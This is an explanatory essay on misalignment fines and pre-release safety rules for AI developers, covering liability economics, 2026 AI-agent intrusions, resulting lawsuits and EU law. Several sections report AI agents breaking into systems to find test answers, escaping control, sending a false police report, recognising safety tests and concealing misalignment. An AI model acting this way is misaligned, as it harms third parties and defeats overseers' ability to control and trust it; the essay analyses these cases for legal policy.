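# Misalignment fines and alignment red tape: making AI developers pay for the risks they impose on others

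## Why might developers take more risk than is good for everyone else?

A misalignment fine is any charge, such as a penalty, damages award or tax, on an AI developer for harm, or the risk of harm, from a system that acts in ways its makers and users did not intend. Alignment red tape is any duty to produce evidence that a system is safe, or that it does what its makers intend, before a company may train it further, use it or release it. Both phrases are descriptive labels with no established technical meaning, and "red tape" carries no judgement about whether the paperwork is worthwhile. In an online discussion, Chatwell, a former banker, considered fining AI companies for putting misaligned systems into the economy. He preferred rules like those that make banks hold capital against losses, because he doubted that the companies would set money aside for fines when doing so lowers their return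 on equity.

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) keeps the profit from releasing a system, while much of the harm the system might do would fall on people who did not build or buy it. Misalignment fines and alignment red tape both respond to this problem.

### Harm outside the sale

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the idea with a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. A brake failure could injure the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in buying the car. Many harms from AI would also fall on outsiders. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the harm falls mostly on the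 defendants. A system trained towards a faulty objective and then built into critical infrastructure could hurt a large part of society. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, would be too diffuse to pin on any one company, and some would fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone alive today. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who wants to use punitive damages against the largest of these risks, starts from the same concept in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024).

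Misalignment means an AI system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developer and its user did not intend. In the magazine Noema, Weil describes a hypothetical drug company whose AI system resorts to deceit and coercion that neither the company nor the system's creator wanted.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. Direct alignment can fail when the operator works out what it wants, when it conveys that to the system, or when the system turns the goal into actions. In one of their examples, Ted builds a tool for screening job applicants and removes race from the training data to avoid bias. Direct alignment fails because the tool still picks up race from names, addresses and schools,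 and makes biased decisions. In the other, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is driving political polarisation, and leaves it running. Mark's system does what he wants, so it is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

The distinction matters for the design of a fine because a charge on unintended behaviour alone would apply to Ted but not to Mark, even though Mark's externality is probably larger. Real systems raise both concerns. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) collects studies of models that manipulate users, help with bioweapons, recognise safety tests and sometimes conceal their misalignment. A model that helps a user build a weapon may be doing exactly what that user intended, so "misaligned" describes it poorly, even though the harm to third parties is clear.

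### Why customers and competitors do not fix it

Customers push companies towards safety, up to a point. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker would have the right incentive to make it safe even without legal pressure. AI customers know far less than that. As Askell and colleagues point out, passengers cannot judge aviation software, and people who buy access to a neural network are in much the same position. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a bad plan if the failure might be irreversible.

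Better information would not fully correct developers' incentives, because buyers discount a risky model only for the risk to themselves. A bank that knew everything about a model would still have no commercial reason to pay extra for one less likely to help someone attack a hospital on another continent. The exception is a failure broad enough to harm the developer and its customers along with everyone else. Askell and colleagues accept that a company will consider some of that harm, though it may give it too little weight.

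Competition can push developers to take more risk. Suppose several companies are racing to build the same kind of system, and finishing first earns more than finishing second. If one of them cuts its safety testing to move faster, it improves its expected place at the others' expense, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. They end up in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them took care, but each has a reason not to. Chatwell thinks the leading AI companies have no choice but to continue an arms race unless the rules change. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that a slowdown might benefit the world, provided that its global peers agreed and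 someone could enforce the deal.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. It requires at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and in many industries late entrants do better. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues do not believe but assume in order to study a worst case. Drug companies also race to market, yet without a general collapse in safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. This suggests that the race results from weak rules at least as much as from anything particular to AI. Even so, knowing the danger may not be enough to stop people from deploying a system. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people could still gain from deploying a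 system they knew might end humanity, since each person's share of the risk can be small next to the benefit, and someone else may deploy it anyway.

### Paying afterwards, or proving safety first

The law can make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, or it can require developers to show that a system is safe enough before they release it.

Liability has two main forms. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applying mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

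His model shows how each rule affects incentives. Let *x* be spending on precautions, *h* the harm from an accident, and *p*(*x*) the probability of that accident, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society, *x\**, minimizes the sum of precaution spending and expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Strict liability makes the injurer bear this whole sum, so it chooses *x\**. Negligence also leads the injurer to choose *x\** if the court sets its standard of care there, because the injurer would be liable for damages if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

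Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they lead an injurer to undertake. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays for its precautions but leaves the remaining expected harm, *p*(*x\**)*h*, with the victims, so it does more of the activity than it should. Shavell adds that the same problem affects any behaviour that courts find hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. This seems to be the more important half of the analysis for AI, because the risky choice may be the decision to release a system at all rather than a shortcut in testing. Negligence also requires a court to know both the right level of care and the actual level, while under strict liability it needs only to observe the harm.

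Neither rule forbids anything. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, uses the old example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. A ban would stop the fires, but it would also stop the trains. If the railway has to pay for the crops instead, it keeps running only if the trains are worth more than the damage. He also points to workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for injuries on the job regardless of fault. Machines then acquired safety devices and accident rates fell. Other things were changing in factories at the same time, so this history supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect was. One commenter argued that malicious users pose a harder problem for AI, because they adapt, whereas a manufacturer can design against careless users once and for all. A single malicious act could also bankrupt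 a company whose product does more good than harm, the commenter noted.

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity is expected to do to others, and the company pays it whether or not the harm happens. Economists have built formal models of such taxes for AI. Their main advantage is that they still work on a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could order. Such a company has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take part in the risky activity, because it doesn't pay for any harm beyond what it can afford.

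### An illustrative release

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion could earn $2 billion from a release that has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm to third parties. The expected harm is $5 billion, so on average the release leaves the world $3 billion worse off, ignoring any value users get beyond what they pay. The $5 trillion and $800 billion figures come from a comparison by the policy writer Dean Ball, which *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes and develops. The $2 billion and the 0.1% are assumptions.

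| Rule | Expected charge | Developer's expected gain | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Negligence, and the developer took due care | $0 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, and the developer could pay $5 trillion | $5 billion | −$3 billion | No |
| Strict liability, and the developer is worth $800 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Pigouvian tax | $5 billion | −$3 billion | No |

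In the fourth row, the law requires full compensation, but the developer still releases because it can't lose more than everything it has. A 0.1% chance of losing $800 billion costs it $0.8 billion in expectation, or 16% of the expected harm. Full liability would stop this release only if the company were worth more than $2 trillion. The release is bad for the world at any probability of disaster above 0.04%, but it stays profitable for the developer up to 0.25%. The exact valuation makes little difference to this result. Bloomberg put Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026, which would raise the expected cost to just under $1 billion.

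Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes. Baker replies that their incentive is large but still much too small. He also thinks that $800 billion overstates what a company can lose, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, and he caps the loss at $400 billion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same disaster, the company in his example counts only $40 million of the $500 million expected harm. In a version where each extra dollar spent on safety does less than the one before, the company spends $13.3 million on precautions when $35.2 million would be best for society, and leaves more than $100 million of expected harm in place. The exact figures depend on the curve he chose, but the company still spends too little so long as the harm exceeds what it can lose and it weighs its prospects by their expected value. Managers who especially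 dread ruin would be more careful than this arithmetic implies.

The table makes the tax look better than it is, because the 0.1% is treated as known. Nobody can currently measure that number for a real system. If a tax authority guessed 0.01%, it would charge $0.5 billion and the release would go ahead.

### Shavell's four tests

Whether to rely on liability or safety rules is an old question for dangerous industries. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell identifies four considerations that decide the answer.

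If companies understand their activities better than the state does, liability lets them use that knowledge, while a regulator may set the wrong standard. Frontier developers surely know more about their models than any authority does. But Askell and colleagues doubt that developers themselves can measure the risk well, so liability's advantage over regulation is smaller than it would be for a factory.

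The strongest reason for acting before release is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Liability works only if the defendant has assets close to the harm it might cause. A frontier developer can cover most ordinary claims, but in the example it can cover less than a sixth of the damage from the catastrophe.

Developers may take too much risk if they expect to escape suit for the harm they cause. An intrusion by an identifiable AI system may be traceable to its developer, but a gradual loss of public trust leaves no evidence that a court could use. The textbook correction is to raise damages, so that if only half of injurers ever face liability, those who do pay double. This works for small harms, but not when the basic award would already bankrupt the company or when a disaster leaves no functioning courts.

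The liability system has administrative costs only when somebody suffers harm, but those costs are high. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulation costs money on every release, including the harmless ones. With only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, that cost might be small compared with $5 billion of expected harm, if the rules have the right target. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on how people use AI would deter adoption by raising users' compliance costs, and that rules defined by a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may quickly go out of date.

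The tests, then, mostly favour liability for everyday harms and rules before release for catastrophes. Since one model can cause both, it may be a mistake to choose only one remedy. Shavell (1983) reaches a similar result in general terms in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Using both remedies generally does better than using either alone, because regulators lack the knowledge to set the right standard, and liability is too weak when some injurers cannot pay and others escape suit.

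## What does a developer owe today if its system causes harm against instructions?

In 2026, models belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, apparently without anyone asking them to. As far as public reports show, no court or regulator had made either company pay a fine or damages by early December. Existing law gives victims some ways to seek compensation, but it was written with human hackers and ordinary products in mind. Most of these victims also probably lost too little for a lawsuit to be worthwhile.

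### The incidents

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to collect public health data. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, it visited three government websites, where it gathered public information but also opened private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the intrusion by 12 August and told the government on 10 September.

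A few weeks later, from 11 to 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents carried out a much larger attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's other models, applications or software packages, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The financial loss is unclear. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive asked for $100 million in computing power instead of suing, but that figure is not an estimate of the loss.

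On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) mentions other incidents, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July and agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

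People disagree about whether the systems acted against instructions. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as something no human directed. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, told Reuters that the logs showed systems following the instructions they had received. Both could be partly right, because the agents had instructions to do well on a test but none to attack a company to do it. This difference could decide the case under some legal rules but hardly matters under others.

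### Investigations and lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about their safety incidents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported these demands as subpoenas. On 26 October the FTC required Anthropic executives to testify. It had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November.

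Even if the FTC decides that a company broke the law, it usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can get an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. An investigation can still be expensive. When Anthropic applied to list its shares, it warned investors that this one could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Senator Josh Hawley also opened a probe of OpenAI in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), but Congress can't fine a company through an inquiry.

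In Australia, the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics, which republishes press reports, says the agent broke no current law, but the police answer doesn't establish that. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology to the inquiry and backed mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) summarises. They include options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. HeadTopics expects no consequences for OpenAI over the June breach.

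Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that OpenAI's agents had not attacked, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that Hugging Face had indicated it would not sue and that Nvidia was buying the company, so he thought it important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST wants an injunction and its legal costs, but no damages, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*.

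LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property themselves. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's argument that OpenAI's conduct diverted work and resources into responding to the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. But under this law, private claimants can win only injunctions and the return of what the defendant took from them, not compensation for harm. If LASST wins, OpenAI may have to change how it tests its models without compensating anyone for the July attack.

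OpenAI faced a bigger threat on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

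Bonta wants court-ordered changes, any profits OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. With two named defendants, 80 incidents at one violation each would cost $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the July attack as a violation instead would make it $3.5 million, which is still trivial for OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost far more because there may be many more of them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge in that case had counted individual marketing communications as violations. So OpenAI's largest penalty may be for what it told the public about its safeguards, and a rival that ran the same tests but promised less would owe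 less.

### Negligence and the missed precaution

A victim that sued for its own losses would probably start with negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take a reasonable precaution, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts often explain which precautions are reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. If better monitoring of a test would cost $1 million and remove a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, then *PL* is $2.5 million and leaving out the monitoring is negligent. Shavell's optimal level of care comes from the same comparison, applied to each extra dollar of precaution.

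The victim has to name the precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when the developer holds the evidence. California's complaint shows what a negligence suit might look like, though it isn't one. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, ran training and experiments without protections that it includes in released models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Courts have not yet tested any of this, but if the state can prove its allegations, monitoring is the obvious precaution that OpenAI missed.

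OpenAI's point that other labs have the same problem would help its defense, but a court can still find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports another defence, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered at a conference. He called the attack a complete error but rejected the state's account of it, and argued that some risks appear only when a product is used in the real world. This doesn't fit the July attack very well, because OpenAI had not released those models to the public, though it may be a sound argument for releasing systems gradually. The dispute is about how securely OpenAI tested the models. Altman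 added that he had moved 25% of production engineers to safety work. California's rules of evidence stop a claimant from using later improvements like this to prove earlier carelessness, so that companies don't have to choose between fixing a problem and defending a lawsuit.

Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the provision. The company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it, so the statute doesn't create strict liability. The company would be liable regardless of how careful it was only if a court treated the testing as abnormally dangerous.

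For a hacked company, the type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than proving carelessness. Negligence law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, and courts often deny recovery for purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles. A company that spent weeks investigating an intrusion has mostly lost staff time. It could argue that the attack damaged its systems or data, but that would be hard to show if an agent only read some files. The Philadelphia police would have an even weaker claim for the hours they spent on a false report.

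### Is a model a product?

A victim may do better under product liability than under negligence, because a seller can owe damages for a defective product without having been careless. The advantage is limited in many American states, which require a victim who challenges a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, and this is close to naming a missed precaution. California lets some victims win by showing instead that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

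The rule covers only products, and for decades courts hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. It suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might count as a product. A chatbot is software that produces words, so both plaintiffs and developers can cite the decision.

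*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American ruling on the question. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the company's Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case and before the facts had been proven, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so there is no trial verdict or appeal ruling for later courts to follow.

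In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide make similar claims. They allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Foreseeable misuse does not automatically defeat a product claim, so OpenAI's argument may depend on how predictable it was that a distressed teenager would use the chatbot this way.

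State governments have mostly avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product by alleging deception, which they can prove without answering it. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida had already sued both the company and Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

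The chatbot cases only partly apply to hacking agents. Breaking into a computer isn't expressing an idea, so the worry in the mushroom case mostly disappears. Victims who never bought the product can also sue in many states, including California. But product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face. So a court could decide that ChatGPT is a product and still find that the July attack didn't involve one. The victim would have a better claim if a released agent had carried out the same attack, which is strange if the danger is the same.

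### Computer-crime law and intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) avoids the problem of financial loss. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and, for example, obtain information from it. It also allows victims to sue, typically if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. That loss can include the cost of investigating an attack and restoring data, the expenses a company like Hugging Face would want to recover.

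Intent would be hard to establish. If an employee hacks a competitor to help the company, a court can attribute the employee's intent to the employer, but American law has no settled rule for attributing an AI agent's apparent intentions to anyone. The engineers who started the test presumably intended the agents to solve it, but it would be much harder to prove that they intended the agents to access Hugging Face. The CFAA also excludes claims for negligent software design, which would be an obstacle for a victim whose real complaint is that OpenAI built or contained its agents carelessly.

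LASST bases its unfair competition claim on California's computer-crime law, which covers a person who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided learning what was happening. It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber guardrails and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

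The statute against blaming autonomous AI may help LASST less than it hopes. It removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove knowledge. OpenAI could accept responsibility for everything its agents did and still deny that anyone there knew about it. California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs does not settle whether it knew. Ignoring them would support a finding of wilful blindness, but missing them would suggest only carelessness.

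Later incidents should be easier to prove. A company that knows its agents have escaped more than 80 times will struggle to say that the next escape surprised it. General knowledge that escapes happen is still weaker than knowledge of a particular attack, however. Whitmer thinks the same legal theory would apply to other AI companies' incidents.

### The European Union

The EU has settled by legislation whether software counts as a product, a question American courts are answering case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, and so covers AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial change to a model, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new rules. Free and open-source software is exempt unless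 it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. When judging safety, courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements. A developer remains responsible for defects that arise after release if they come from updates or other software under its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

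The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. This defence could be important for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their makers.

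Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies or governments. They can recover only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Hugging Face and the operator of a Medicare portal would therefore have no claim, and a model still in internal testing might not count as on the market anyway. The parents in a case like *Raine*, or a patient injured when a released agent disabled a hospital's computers, would be in a much better position than under most American state laws.

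How much this helps a particular victim depends on national law, because a directive doesn't bind private companies by itself. EU governments had until 9 December 2026 to write this one into their own legislation. In a country that missed the deadline, courts have to apply the old law and interpret it as closely to the new rules as its wording allows.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. If they proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it to claim, including for losses that the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because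 it expected no agreement between governments and the European Parliament, and it formally did so later that year. A European company that suffers an attack like the one on Hugging Face must therefore rely on ordinary national fault rules, and will usually have to prove what the developer did wrong.

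## How could a court or regulator establish that misalignment caused the harm?

A law that fines developers has to specify what triggers the fine. The obvious trigger is harm. A legislature could also limit the fine to harm from conduct that neither the developer nor the user intended, or it could fine developers for a bad test result or a near miss (an incident with limited harm that shows a much larger harm could have happened). The choice of trigger determines what a court or regulator has to prove and how much of the evidence is held by the company that would pay.

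### Four possible triggers

If any harm is enough for liability, the victim has to prove only a loss and that the system caused it. The victim has records of the loss, but the developer and its customers usually hold the logs that connect the loss to the system. In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the finance professor Wei Jiang uses spoofing to explain the appeal of liability based on outcomes. Spoofing is placing orders and then cancelling them to move a price, and it is a crime in the United States if the trader intends to deceive. In simulations, AI trading agents have learned to do this without any instruction to deceive, because it made money. A court might find no intent to deceive in such a case, though other traders would lose just as much. Jiang also doubts that testimony and document requests can explain an opaque model's decisions, so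 she wants developers to record how they rewarded, constrained and trained the model.

A developer could exploit this trigger by keeping poor logs or by releasing its system through a small company with few assets. Victims could exploit it by blaming an AI system for losses they would have suffered anyway. Developers would also pay for deliberate misuse and ordinary mistakes, which makes this trigger much broader than a fine for misalignment.

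If the fine covers only unintended conduct, someone has to prove what the developer and the user each wanted. The evidence is in their instructions, settings and training records, which they control. The definition of misalignment then matters too. An article in Lawfare describes it as the gap between a system's behaviour and its intended purpose, which could include a system that does its job badly. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) excludes a system that understands what people want, tries to do it and fails, because that is a lack of capability. Under Boeglin's definition, a developer could argue that its agent broke into a computer only because it misread a warning page. The developer could also describe the system's purpose so broadly that little falls outside it.

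For a near miss, the regulator has to prove that something much worse could have happened. *Foom Liability* describes an imagined AI system that releases scandalous evidence about influential people who had warned about AI gaining power, and is then shut down without clear harm to innocent people. Its rough guess at the penalty is $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, because a much larger one would leave only the wealthiest organisations able to work on advanced AI. Such a wide range is understandable because there is no loss to measure. Proof is also difficult because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and can describe the event as a successful shutdown.

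A failed test is the easiest trigger to prove, because the regulator has to show only that the test was sound and that the system failed it, without identifying a victim or proving what caused an injury. But the developer could train the system on similar questions, choose an easy test or stop testing, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. An earlier trigger therefore makes causation less of a problem but leaves the regulator more dependent on the developer, because nobody else may ever hear about a failed test, whereas a company that has lost money has a reason to complain.

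### One intrusion, four explanations

Suppose an employee at a furniture retailer asks an AI agent to collect a rival's wholesale prices. A software company built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The agent finds a leaked password, logs into the rival's ordering system, copies the price list and crashes the server, which costs the rival $3 million. The rows below differ only in who pays for this loss.

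| Explanation | What the records show | Who pays if liability depends on fault | Who pays if the developer is strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The employee told the agent to break in | The employee, and perhaps the retailer | The developer, unless the court treats the employee's crime as the cause |
| Poor instructions | The employee wrote "whatever it takes" but did not want a break-in | Probably the retailer | The developer |
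| Configuration error | The software company had switched off a step requiring human approval | The software company | The developer |
| Misalignment | The instructions and settings were sound, and the agent got round them | The developer if it was careless, otherwise nobody | The developer |

A rule based on fault fits the misalignment row worst. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the victim can't recover damages from anyone, even though a misalignment fine is meant to cover exactly this case.

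The boundaries between the rows are also unclear. Jiang retells an anecdote in which researchers asked an AI system to design a railway network with the lowest risk of collisions, and it stopped all the trains. One could blame the instruction for leaving out the need to transport passengers, or the system for lacking the common sense to assume it. The retailer and the developer would have the same argument over "whatever it takes".

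Investigators can run the same model again from the same starting point, change one condition and count what happens, which they can't do with a human employee. Suppose the error was leaving an approval step off, and the agent breaks in during 30 of 100 runs with the step off but 3 of 100 with it on. The share of break-ins that the error accounts for is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, where *p*₁ is the rate with the error and *p*₀ the rate without it. In this example, the share is 90%. It passes one half when the error more than doubles the risk. Some American courts have used that threshold in toxic exposure cases, where the claimant must show that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm.

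Now suppose that clearer instructions, with the approval step still off, would have reduced the break-ins from 30 to 6. By the same formula, the poor instructions account for 80% of the break-ins. The two shares add up to 170% because most of the break-ins would not have happened without both mistakes. The experiment shows that each mistake mattered, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the $3 million.

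Investigators could also substitute a competitor's model. If that model broke in during only 2 runs under the original conditions, the victim would have good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, which many states require victims to show in a product claim. These tests depend on the developer keeping the exact version of the model and letting someone else test it. The websites may also have changed since the incident, and a model that detects a re-enactment may behave better than it did the first time.

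Under strict liability, the rival would not need to show what anyone intended or which precaution they missed. It would still have to prove that this agent entered its system and that the intrusion, rather than an existing fault, crashed its server.

Even under strict liability, a victim might have to prove something close to misalignment. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. But courts apply strict liability only to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother minks on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their kittens. Washington's Supreme Court refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because the risk of frightening minks is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. Similarly, if a court held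 developers strictly liable because AI systems can escape human control, the victim might have to show that the loss came from that danger. A statute could avoid this by covering all harm from specified systems.

### Judging an agent by legal standards

Boeglin, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks developers should teach AI systems the legal norms that already apply to people who act for others. He says the law's usual role in this field is to penalise badly aligned systems, and he wants it to help align them as well. Under agency law, for example, a human agent has "actual authority" to do what they can reasonably infer that the principal they work for wants, given what the principal has communicated and the facts the agent knows or should know. This includes steps reasonably necessary for the job.

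This standard would help with the furniture case. An assistant told to get prices "whatever it takes" could reasonably call suppliers or buy a market report, but could not reasonably infer that the employer wanted a break-in. The agent would have exceeded its authority despite the poor instruction, and more responsibility would shift to the developer. If the employee had ordered the break-in, the user would look more responsible, although agency law does not require an agent to commit a crime.

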